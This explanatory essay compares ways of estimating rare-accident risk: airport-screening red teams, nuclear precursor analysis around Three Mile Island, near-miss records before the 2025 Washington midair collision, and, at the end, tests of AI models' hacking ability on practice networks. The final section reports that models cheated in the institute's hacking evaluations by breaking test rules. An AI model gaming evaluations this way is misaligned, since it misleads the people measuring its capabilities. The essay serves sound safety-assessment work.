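A red team measures the share of attempted attacks that succeed, which is easy to mistake for the chance of an attack. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is that share multiplied by the number of attempts. At a success rate of 96 per cent, one attempt a century would lead to about one successful attack a century, while one attempt a year would lead to about 24 every 25 years. To estimate the number of attempts, officials need other evidence, such as intelligence about what terrorist groups want and can do.

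Hundreds of passengers probably boarded with guns in 1999, and none of them hijacked a plane. Screeners found 1,570 firearms that year. If they missed 20 per cent, as in the 1987 tests, about 390 more got through. If they missed two-thirds, as in the study that Dzakovic described, more than 3,000 did, though that is probably too high because most people who forget they are carrying a gun don't hide it well.

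According to the 9/11 Commission, many officials before 2001 mistakenly took the lack of hijackings as proof that screening worked. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986. If each year is treated as an independent trial, the 14 years without a hijacking from 1987 to 2000 are compatible with a yearly chance of a hijacking of about 20 per cent. And if the red team's testers could usually get through, there were probably no hijackings because few people had tried.

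The share of attackers who succeed isn't fixed either, because they choose their method. Al-Qaeda's men took surveillance flights and chose weapons that would probably get through screening. A better checkpoint may deter some attackers and lead others to look for another way in. Testers know the procedures well and don't risk prison, so they may succeed more often than an ordinary criminal.

A red team that finds nothing gives even less information, and the same caution applies to hacking tests of AI models. Even with many attempts, the result depends on the team's methods. In 1998, according to Dzakovic, screeners caught about 90 per cent of the field inspectors' objects but only about 10 per cent of the red team's. A team can also test only the attacks it thinks of. Even if screeners had caught every banned weapon the FAA's red team tried to smuggle onto a plane, the hijackers could still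 have walked through the same checkpoints with permitted knives.

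## Reactor near misses and the Three Mile Island accident

The FAA's red team could measure how often airport screening failed, but not how often a terrorist would try to get past it. Nuclear engineers try to estimate the equivalent of both rates for reactors. Equipment faults correspond to the terrorist's attempts, and they happen often enough to count. Engineers then work out how likely the plant's safeguards are to fail after a fault.

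### Event trees

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so water has to keep flowing through the core, which holds the fuel. Without enough water, the fuel overheats and may melt. Engineers call this severe core damage, or a core melt if much of the fuel melts.

An event tree starts with a fault that could lead to core damage and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Suppose the main pumps that help carry heat away from a reactor fail once every two years. Backup pumps should then start, but they fail one time in 100. If the backup pumps fail, the operators can inject emergency water into the core, but this fails one time in 50.

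| Backup pumps | Emergency water | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | Safe |
| Fail | Works | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0049 | Safe |
| Fail | Fails | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0001 | Core damage |

This reactor would suffer core damage about once in 10,000 years. The failure rates come from a second kind of diagram, the fault tree, which sets out why a safeguard might not work. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives the example of a pump that might fail because of a faulty switch, too little power or a valve that will not open. Real analyses are much bigger. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 309 event trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*).

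Multiplying the rates is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one in ten failures of the backup pumps has a cause that also stops the emergency water, such as a power cut. When the backup pumps fail, the chance that the emergency water also fails is about 12 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) instead of 2 per cent. Core damage becomes six times as frequent, or about once in 1,700 years.

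### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first full analysis of this kind for commercial nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975. Rasmussen's team estimated one core damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

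Regulators at the time worried most about a sudden break in a reactor's largest pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and everyday faults contributed more to the risk, and that mistakes by operators and maintenance staff also added a lot to it. The next serious accident, at Three Mile Island, involved both a small leak and operator error.

*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum article, gives reasons to doubt that WASH-1400 deserves credit for foreseeing the accident. The study's 21 volumes contain so many small predictions that a later reader can easily find one that matches. The team also did not analyse the Three Mile Island type of reactor. But the emphasis on small leaks and human error was one of the study's main conclusions, so it is better evidence of foresight than a passage picked out afterwards.

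In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It recommended applying the same kind of analysis to precursors as they occurred. Sattison (2004) writes in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident, the NRC set up a programme to do this.

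### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal reduced the water supply to a steam generator at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. With less water, the generator took less heat from the reactor's cooling water, so the pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) records that the valve opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open.

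Cooling water was now escaping through the valve. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them off because a gauge showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The reading was misleading because water was boiling elsewhere in the system and the steam was pushing more water up into the tank. After about 20 minutes, the operators realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed another valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and its fuel was unharmed.

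Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, much the same thing happened at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both this reactor and the one at Davis-Besse. The main water supply to the steam generators failed, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. The relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps for the same reason as before. This time the reactor was at nearly full power, and the leak continued for more than two hours. About half the core melted.

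Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo 13 months before the accident that the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse could have uncovered the core under other conditions. He urged the company to tell operators when they could safely stop the pumps. Colleagues in another department worried that leaving the pumps running might fill the pressuriser completely, which operators had learned to avoid. The company had not settled the question by the time of the accident. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that both the company and the NRC had looked into the Davis-Besse event, but neither had told other plants what the operators should have done.

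The near miss at Davis-Besse therefore showed what kind of accident could happen and most of the steps leading to it, including the operators' mistake. Nobody had calculated how likely a repeat was, but Dunn didn't need a probability to know what instruction to give. After Three Mile Island, operators did learn the lesson. In February 1980 a relief valve stuck open at the Crystal River plant in Florida, and about 70 per cent of one set of instruments stopped working or gave false readings. The operator kept the emergency pumps running because there was too little information to justify stopping them. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the reactor building, but the core was safe.

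### From near misses to a rate

The first precursor study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered US reactors from 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports that plants had sent to the regulator, read 529 closely and identified 169 precursors. For each precursor, they used event trees to calculate a *conditional probability*, the chance that the event would have ended in severe core damage given what had already gone wrong. For 52 of them, that probability was about one in 1,000 or higher.

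They did this in two ways, which the imaginary reactor can illustrate. If the main and backup pumps both fail, only the emergency water is left, so the conditional probability is 0.02. If a test shows that the backup pumps have been broken for a month, but the main pumps kept working, the analyst has to multiply 0.02 by the chance that the main pumps would have failed in that month. That chance is about 0.5/12, or 0.04, so the result is roughly 0.0008.

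To estimate the rate for the whole industry, the analyst adds up the conditional probabilities of the events in which a dangerous fault actually occurred and divides by the reactor-years of operation:

rate ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / reactor-years

US reactors had accumulated 432 reactor-years of operation. The figures below come from *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a 1983 memo by Minogue, the NRC's director of research. The last contribution was calculated by subtraction.

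| Event | Conditional probability | Contribution per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Fire at Browns Ferry, Alabama, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| Instrument failure at Rancho Seco, California, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | – | About 0.7 |
| Total | – | 4.5 |

Three Mile Island has a conditional probability of 1 because the core was damaged, and it accounts for about half the total. Minarick and Kukielka gave a range of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 because they thought the sum might count some failures more than once. A broken pump, for example, could be a precursor itself and also raise the failure rates used to score other precursors. The low end is therefore below the 2.3 per 1,000 found by dividing one accident by 432. Wheatley and colleagues say a probability of 1 is too high for Three Mile Island, since the same circumstances would not lead to core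 damage every time.

Without Three Mile Island, the other events still add up to about 2.2 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in 450. This suggests that the near misses could have revealed a high accident rate before the accident. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study's methods and judgements date from after 1979 and the failure rates it used included data from Three Mile Island.

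The 1982 estimate was between 34 and 90 times the 1975 one. If the true rate had been one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of an accident in 432 reactor-years would have been about 2 per cent. Duke Power, a reactor operator, objected that the 1975 figure was for core melts, which it considered about ten times rarer than severe core damage. That could explain part of the gap, but Three Mile Island counts as an accident under either definition. But a single accident is weak evidence about a rate. One in 432 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with any rate from about one in 17,000 to one in 78.

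### The industry's objections

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, concluded in September 1982 that the new estimate was 30 times too high. Its reviewers thought that the event trees left out equipment that real plants had, that the failure rates were too pessimistic, and that operators deserved more credit for their ability to improvise.

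Some of the criticism of the event trees was right. The owner of the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin pointed out that the analysts had misunderstood the reactor's cooling systems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the study, agreed and reduced the probability for one event there from 1.8 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

The dispute over the Browns Ferry fire shows how much depended on judgement. An engineer had started the fire while using a candle to look for air leaks, and it burned through cables that controlled the reactor's cooling. With the main high-pressure supplies gone, operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that weaker pumps could push water in. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, compared the figures that the two teams put into similar event trees. (They worked for the company that had done much of the 1982 study,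 so "independent" is generous.)

| Browns Ferry fire | 1982 study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply fails | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Operators fail to lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply fails | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Severe core damage | 0.39 | At most 0.0036 |

Core damage required the high-pressure supply to fail and then one of the other two failures to occur. The study's figures give a probability of core damage of 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or 0.325, and a later failure of long-term cooling could raise this to 0.39. INPO's figures give 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035. INPO presumably used 0.05 in the first row because the operators had other ways to supply water at high pressure, including one that needed a short piece of pipe stored nearby. But the operators never had to try these, so nobody knows whether they would have worked 19 times out of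 20.

Minogue replied that INPO's factor of 30 did not apply to the overall rate. When his staff compared the two sets of figures on the same basis, they differed by a factor of four to seven. INPO had also spread the Three Mile Island accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of worldwide operation without looking for precursors in the extra years, which cut the accident's contribution by almost three-quarters. INPO had also given credit for repairs made after 1979, although the study covered the years before. After the reviews, the study's contractors lowered their estimate slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000.

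The improvisation INPO discussed can also either help or do harm. Operators at Browns Ferry saved the core by using equipment in an unplanned way, but operators at Three Mile Island turned a manageable leak into a serious accident by cutting back pumps that were working.

The disagreement continued after 2000. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared risk estimates for ten serious safety violations since that year and found that the industry's averaged about 13 per cent of the NRC's. This probably overstates the gap, because he chose from the cases that the NRC had rated most serious.

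### Where Davis-Besse ranked

Minogue thought the study was more reliable for identifying important events than for estimating a rate. He wrote that the 52 leading precursors were a "reasonably defensible set". Their order is harder to defend, since Rancho Seco came third in the study but sixteenth in INPO's version, with a probability about 700 times lower.

Even after Three Mile Island, the method ranked the near miss that most resembled it, the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, only 44th of the 52, with a conditional probability of about one in 800. Judging by the order of the two lists, Davis-Besse was also the precursor that INPO ranked second only to Three Mile Island and gave a higher probability than the study did, up to one in 100.

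A likely reason for the study's low score is that its event trees mostly covered whether equipment would work when needed. They could not represent well the case where operators misunderstood the situation and turned off working equipment. Minogue acknowledged that risk analyses did not model this kind of mistake well, though Dunn's memo had described it in words.

The list of 52 also includes a relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island itself on 29 March 1978, one day after the reactor first started up and almost exactly a year before the accident.

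### Whether reactors became safer

For 1980 and 1981, analysts using the same approach found 58 precursors and estimated 1.6 severe core damage events per 10,000 reactor-years. This was about a tenth of the low end of the earlier range, but still three times the 1975 estimate. Precursors were about as common as before but less dangerous. Sattison attributes the reduced danger partly to more reliable safeguards and added protection.

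Some of the fall may be luck. Three events in 432 reactor-years had produced most of the earlier total. The number of precursors suggests that 1980 and 1981 together had about 150 reactor-years, so the old rate would give about one such event in that time, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

Officials also tended to assume that accidents would not recur once plants had dealt with their causes. In August 1982 the NRC sent a summary of the study to the boards that decided on reactor licences. In the covering memo, *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) wrote that changes the NRC had already required should address about 85 per cent of the risk. The three worst events accounted for almost the same share of the 4.5 per 1,000. Fixing the causes of past accidents is sensible, but it doesn't rule out other serious failures. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost its main water supply, and an operator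 then cut off the emergency supply by mistake. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at one in 100.

The longer record is better evidence of improvement. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, US reactors ran for about 3,440 reactor-years after 1979 without severe core damage. If the rate had stayed at 1.7 per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would have been about 0.3 per cent. Either US reactors became safer or the first estimate was too high, and probably both. But by the rule of three, the record shows only that the rate was below about nine per 10,000. Wheatley and colleagues' estimate of 0.6 per 10,000 for those years relies on precursors. Sattison is more cautious about trends because the NRC has repeatedly changed how it selects and analyses precursors.

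### The worldwide record

By 2018 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Five had suffered core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

| Estimate | Rate | Expected number in 15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 |
| US precursors, 1969–79 | 1.7–4.5 per 1,000 | 26–68 |
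| US precursors, 1980–81 | 1.6 per 10,000 | 2.4 |
| Upper limit set by guidelines for new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 |
| Actual | 3.3 per 10,000 | 5 |

The 1980–81 estimate comes closest, although it covered only one country for two years. How well the 1975 estimate holds up depends on how core melts are counted. If the five reactors are treated as independent, the estimate implies a chance of about 0.1 per cent of so many melting. A single earthquake and tsunami caused all three core melts at Fukushima, so they can be counted as one accident. That leaves three accidents, with a probability of about 4 per cent. Some analysts would also leave out Chernobyl because its design was so different. Excluding all Eastern European reactors leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two is about 13 per cent.

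Fukushima also shows that a count of precursors can miss the risk of one cause disabling several safeguards. Using rough severity scores, Wheatley and colleagues calculated a combined rate for Japan, South Korea and India. Without the events of March 2011, it was about 1.4 per 10,000, and those events added 12.1. Before the tsunami, the precursor record in those countries looked much like that of the United States or western Europe. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power and the tsunami flooded most of its backup generators, although these safeguards were supposed to fail separately. At the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, one of four outside power lines survived, and the operators prevented core damage.

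### What the method needs

Precursor analysis requires nearly complete reporting, which is one reason it is hard to copy in other fields or apply to AI incidents. US law obliges nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions. NRC inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, the reporting system behind the 1982 study did not cover failures of the main water supply to steam generators, the fault that began the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had to estimate the frequency of these failures separately.

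The analyst also needs a model of how one failure leads to another, because they cannot score an event that the model leaves out. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models missed 30 per cent of the more significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Reports of such events may be among the most useful, since they reveal possible accidents that nobody had thought to model.

Finally, someone has to know which safeguards remain and how often they fail. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that backup pumps for the steam generators had about a one in 27,000 chance of failing. Operating experience up to 1979 suggested about one in 900, but that estimate came from eight events. Reliability could also differ a hundredfold between plants, depending on the arrangement of pumps, valves and power supplies.

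## Recorded near misses before the 2025 Washington air collision

American nuclear plants must report faults by law, while aviation relies more on voluntary reports and automatic aircraft tracking. Before 2025 these sources had produced thousands of records of helicopters passing close to airliners near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

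The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, spent a year on the case. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy gave Congress the board's analysis of the accident and the records that existed before it.

### How US aviation collects near misses

NASA's confidential reporting system grew out of an earlier crash near Washington. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

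NASA removes the names from each report before anyone else sees it. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The bargain makes sense because the person who made a mistake is often the only one who knows about it, so without the protection the FAA would rarely learn of the mistake or penalise it.

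Airlines run similar programmes for their own staff, and the FAA has one for air traffic controllers. The FAA also keeps a national database of near collisions, with more than 8,700 reports according to Michigan Public (2025). Pilots decide whether to file a report, and generally do so when aircraft come within 500 feet of each other.

Other records come from automatic systems. Airlines download data from their flight recorders to look for unusual manoeuvres, FAA computers use radar to log how close aircraft come to each other, and ground receivers pick up the warnings that collision-avoidance systems give pilots.

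Protection from punishment isn't enough to make people report. Investigators found that pilots in the army brigade that flew the helicopter felt free to raise safety concerns, yet none of them had filed any hazard report in the year before the collision. According to research that the board cited, two other common reasons people don't report are the effort involved and the belief that nothing will change.

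### The collision

Helicopter Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac past the airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Aircraft landing on runway 33 crossed the route at low altitude. NTSB investigators calculated that a helicopter at the maximum altitude over the riverbank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and less if it strayed over the water.

On the night of the accident, the airliner was heading for another runway when a controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33. The helicopter's crew twice told the controller that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, an arrangement called visual separation. They were probably looking at a different aircraft. Only 5 to 7 per cent of arrivals from the south had used runway 33 in the previous year, and some pilots in the helicopter's unit had never encountered an aircraft landing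 there. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew would have thought they were below their altitude limit.

### From encounters to rates

Commercial aircraft made 944,179 take-offs and landings at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, one of them came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of a helicopter, according to The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025). The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that in 85 of these encounters, the two aircraft were within about 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

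Encounters in the wider count occurred once in every 62 operations, or about 13 times a day. The closest encounters occurred once in every 11,100 operations, or about once a fortnight.

There was no collision in those 39 months. By the rule of three, this is compatible with as many as one collision every 13 months, so it was very weak evidence of safety. The 85 closest encounters could have supported a better estimate, but only when combined with the probability that such an encounter ends in a collision. Nuclear engineers calculate similar conditional probabilities for core damage. If the probability were one in 1,000, Washington would have had a collision about every 38 years, and if it were one in 100, about every four years. Nobody seems to have made this calculation before the accident.

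Other sources gave very different counts.

| What was counted near the airport | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020–October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Encounters within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 2.2 |
| Encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 | 2018–February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | April 2023–March 2025 | 15 |
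| Encounters within 1,000 feet on Routes 1 and 4 | 2018–February 2025 | 66 |
| Encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 390 |

The first row comes from 85 reports by pilots. The events in those reports are not the same as the 85 closest radar encounters. The second and third rows differ partly because only one of them includes a helicopter flying 400 feet directly below an airliner. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or to see whether the danger was growing.

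To avoid false alarms, the collision-avoidance system doesn't tell a descending crew to climb or descend when they are less than 900 feet above the ground. The count of cockpit instructions therefore could not include encounters like the fatal one, however often they happened.

All these figures may also reflect selection in hindsight, because investigators collected many of them after the collision, at the airport where it happened. Without the same counts for other busy airports, the figures can't show whether Washington would have stood out. A proposal that local controllers made years earlier is better evidence of foresight.

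### The proposal to move Route 4

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A group of controllers from the airport's tower then proposed moving or removing the section of Route 4 beside the airport, because it was close to the paths of landing and departing aircraft. They repeated the proposal in later years, but the FAA never adopted it. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation from senior management.

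The controllers also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would take extra care there. The collision later happened at one of the hotspots they had identified. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for aircraft moving on the ground and are not part of the specification for that type of chart.

The controllers had identified the kind of accident, the place and the main cause, a route that did not keep helicopters and landing aircraft apart. They did not foresee every step, such as the altimeter errors, which came to light in the investigation. But moving the route would have removed the danger even if no one had known about those errors.

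An FAA order also required annual reviews of helicopter routes, which should have given officials another chance to notice the problem, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews for Washington. It restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed the section of Route 4 from the charts about six weeks later, on 14 March 2025.

### Why nobody put the data together

The NTSB's official statement of the cause, in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes the FAA's failure to evaluate the available data and act on recommendations. It also includes reliance on visual separation, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

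This was partly because no organisation was examining all the data. PSA Airlines, which operated the flight, studied its pilots' reports but had no access to the radar data. The Army didn't take part in the national programme that pools airlines' safety data, and did not collect flight data from its own helicopters. The FAA had access to almost all the data, but had not used its radar records to count close encounters or to check whether helicopters kept below the maximum altitude. When investigators did check, they found that 260 of 523 flights on the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded that altitude at some point.

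When FAA staff did review encounters, they mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. A helicopter crew that had agreed to keep clear of an airliner could pass very close to it without breaking one. An automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, a November 2026 National Academies news release about a study Congress had requested, also criticizes the FAA's focus on compliance.

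Helicopter operators often did not know they had been in a near miss. Their aircraft could set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit without their own pilots hearing anything, and no procedure existed for telling the operators. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.

The Army had too few people to look for such patterns. The safety officer of the helicopter's battalion, who was also a pilot, spent about three-quarters of his time on ground safety and occupational health. The National Academies' committee found that the risk assessment for the fatal flight did not list a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard.

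Better analysis might have strengthened the controllers' case, but it would not necessarily have changed the decision. The controllers had found the dangerous spot without it. They lacked the authority to move a route, and no manager had to explain in writing why it should stay.

### The state of the recommendations

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. Two of the recommendations deal directly with near misses. The board wants the FAA to define close encounters and publish a database of them, and to tell everyone involved in a near miss while the evidence still exists.

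Six months later, Homendy (2026) said in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps. In September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations unacceptable, a rating it also gives when an agency is too slow. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the FAA had by then reviewed helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing those in six major cities.

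The main dispute is over equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB had recommended it for some flights after a 2019 collision in Alaska, and in November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate. The board's simulations suggest such equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the Washington collision. The warning they received came about 20 seconds before and did not include the helicopter's position.

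On 7 December 2026, leaders of the responsible congressional committees announced a compromise bill. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the bill would require ADS-B In equipment by the end of 2031, order a nationwide review of helicopter routes and appoint experts to examine how the FAA manages safety. It would also stop the military from hiding its aircraft's positions on routine flights. *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the bill would probably go into a larger package at the end of the year, but Congress had not yet voted on it.

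### Why people discount near misses

Thousands of encounters that end safely can make an arrangement look reliable. Dillon and Tinsley tested this in experiments in their 2008 paper on near misses.

In one, business students and people who worked in the space industry judged Chris, the fictional manager of an uncrewed spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris had skipped an outside review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings:

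- The mission went smoothly.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in a position that allowed the craft to keep sending data.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong position, and the craft was lost.

Chris made the same decisions in every version. Participants judged Chris less favourably after the loss, but about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, even though the lucky escape had shown that the flaw was real.

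In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover despite a likely dust storm. They all had the same estimate of the chance that a storm would wreck its wheels, but some also learned that the rover had already come through storms unharmed. That group was more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had mainly changed how dangerous the odds felt, rather than what people thought the odds were.

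Surviving a danger can justify some reassurance if the original estimate of the risk was uncertain. If the chance of wheel failure is known to be 40 per cent per storm, a rover would survive three storms about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³), and its survival would not make the fourth storm any safer. If engineers instead think the chance is equally likely to be 40 or 10 per cent, three safe passages would raise the probability of the lower figure to 77 per cent. The expected risk of the next storm would then fall from 25 to about 17 per cent, which is still far too high for a driver to treat the danger as almost gone.

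In later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, people became more cautious when they read about a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when they read about it as a disaster that did not happen. An airport that records "visual separation maintained" is using the second kind of description.

The Washington investigation found a similar bias in the tower, where visual separation had worked so often that controllers expected it to work again, which made a failure harder to notice. Alarms about possible conflicts were also common there, and researchers have estimated that more than 80 per cent of such alarms are a nuisance. But the controller responded to the last one within about six seconds. There is also no direct evidence that this bias explains why the FAA rejected the Route 4 proposals, since the only recorded reason concerns what belongs on a chart.

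### Whether minor incidents predict major ones

The idea that small incidents give warning of large ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often drew this as a triangle and concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would proportionally reduce the serious ones at the top.

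Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records have not survived. The larger problem is that many people who used it forgot that it applied to similar accidents. A factory might have 300 slips a year, each with a one in 30,000 chance of killing someone, and ten overfilled tanks, each with a one in 100 chance of a fatal explosion. The expected number of fatal accidents is then 0.11 a year, almost all from the tanks. Halving the slips would cut incidents by 48 per cent but expected fatal accidents by less than 5 per cent.

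Data sometimes contradict the triangle. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in the Finnish construction industry, years with more reported accidents tended to have fewer deaths. Differences in reporting could explain part of this, since a site that takes safety seriously may record more of its minor accidents.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is the best-known example. Workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system and spouted from a stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The year before, the refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

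But the refinery did have relevant warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the liquid had risen too high in most of the tower's earlier start-ups, and that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. Unlike a worker's cut hand, these events were precursors of the explosion, but BP had not investigated them properly.

The same distinction applies to the Washington figures. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine, with pilots keeping clear of each other as intended, and a campaign to halve the total might have left the most dangerous crossing unchanged. The 2013 near miss was a single event, but it happened where the route crossed the approach, and it was enough to show the controllers what needed to change.

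## Tests of AI hacking ability and the attacks of 2026

The aviation and nuclear power industries have decades of near misses to learn from. AI models have been able to hack for a much shorter time, and as recently as 2024 the best models could barely complete tasks meant for beginners. Developers and governments therefore rely mainly on capability evaluations, in which testers tell a model to attack systems built for the test. In the autumn of 2026 officials reported a rise in attacks by people using AI, so researchers can now compare the tests with what real attackers did.

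### Puzzles and practice networks

The simplest hacking test is a puzzle called "capture the flag". Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to use the weakness to retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, solved them 73 per cent of the time.

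A puzzle tests one skill, but taking over a company's network requires dozens of steps on many computers, so the institute built practice networks called cyber ranges. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Small improvements in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing a long attack. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake ends the attack, it will finish only 19 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 72 per cent. Real models can often recover from a mistake, but this effect helps to explain why they can go from failing a practice network to solving it within a few months. For the same reason, the institute counts completed steps as well as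 completed attacks. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, up from 16 for the best earlier model.

Scores also depend on how long testers let a model work. Testers set the limit in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so its score may be too low. Cheating, which AISI found in all of its hacking evaluations, can make scores too high. If testers check only whether a model finished a task, they give it credit for solutions it reached by breaking the rules of the test.

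### The institute's results

| Model | Practice network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
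| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI develops the GPT models. Cooling Tower simulates a company with industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

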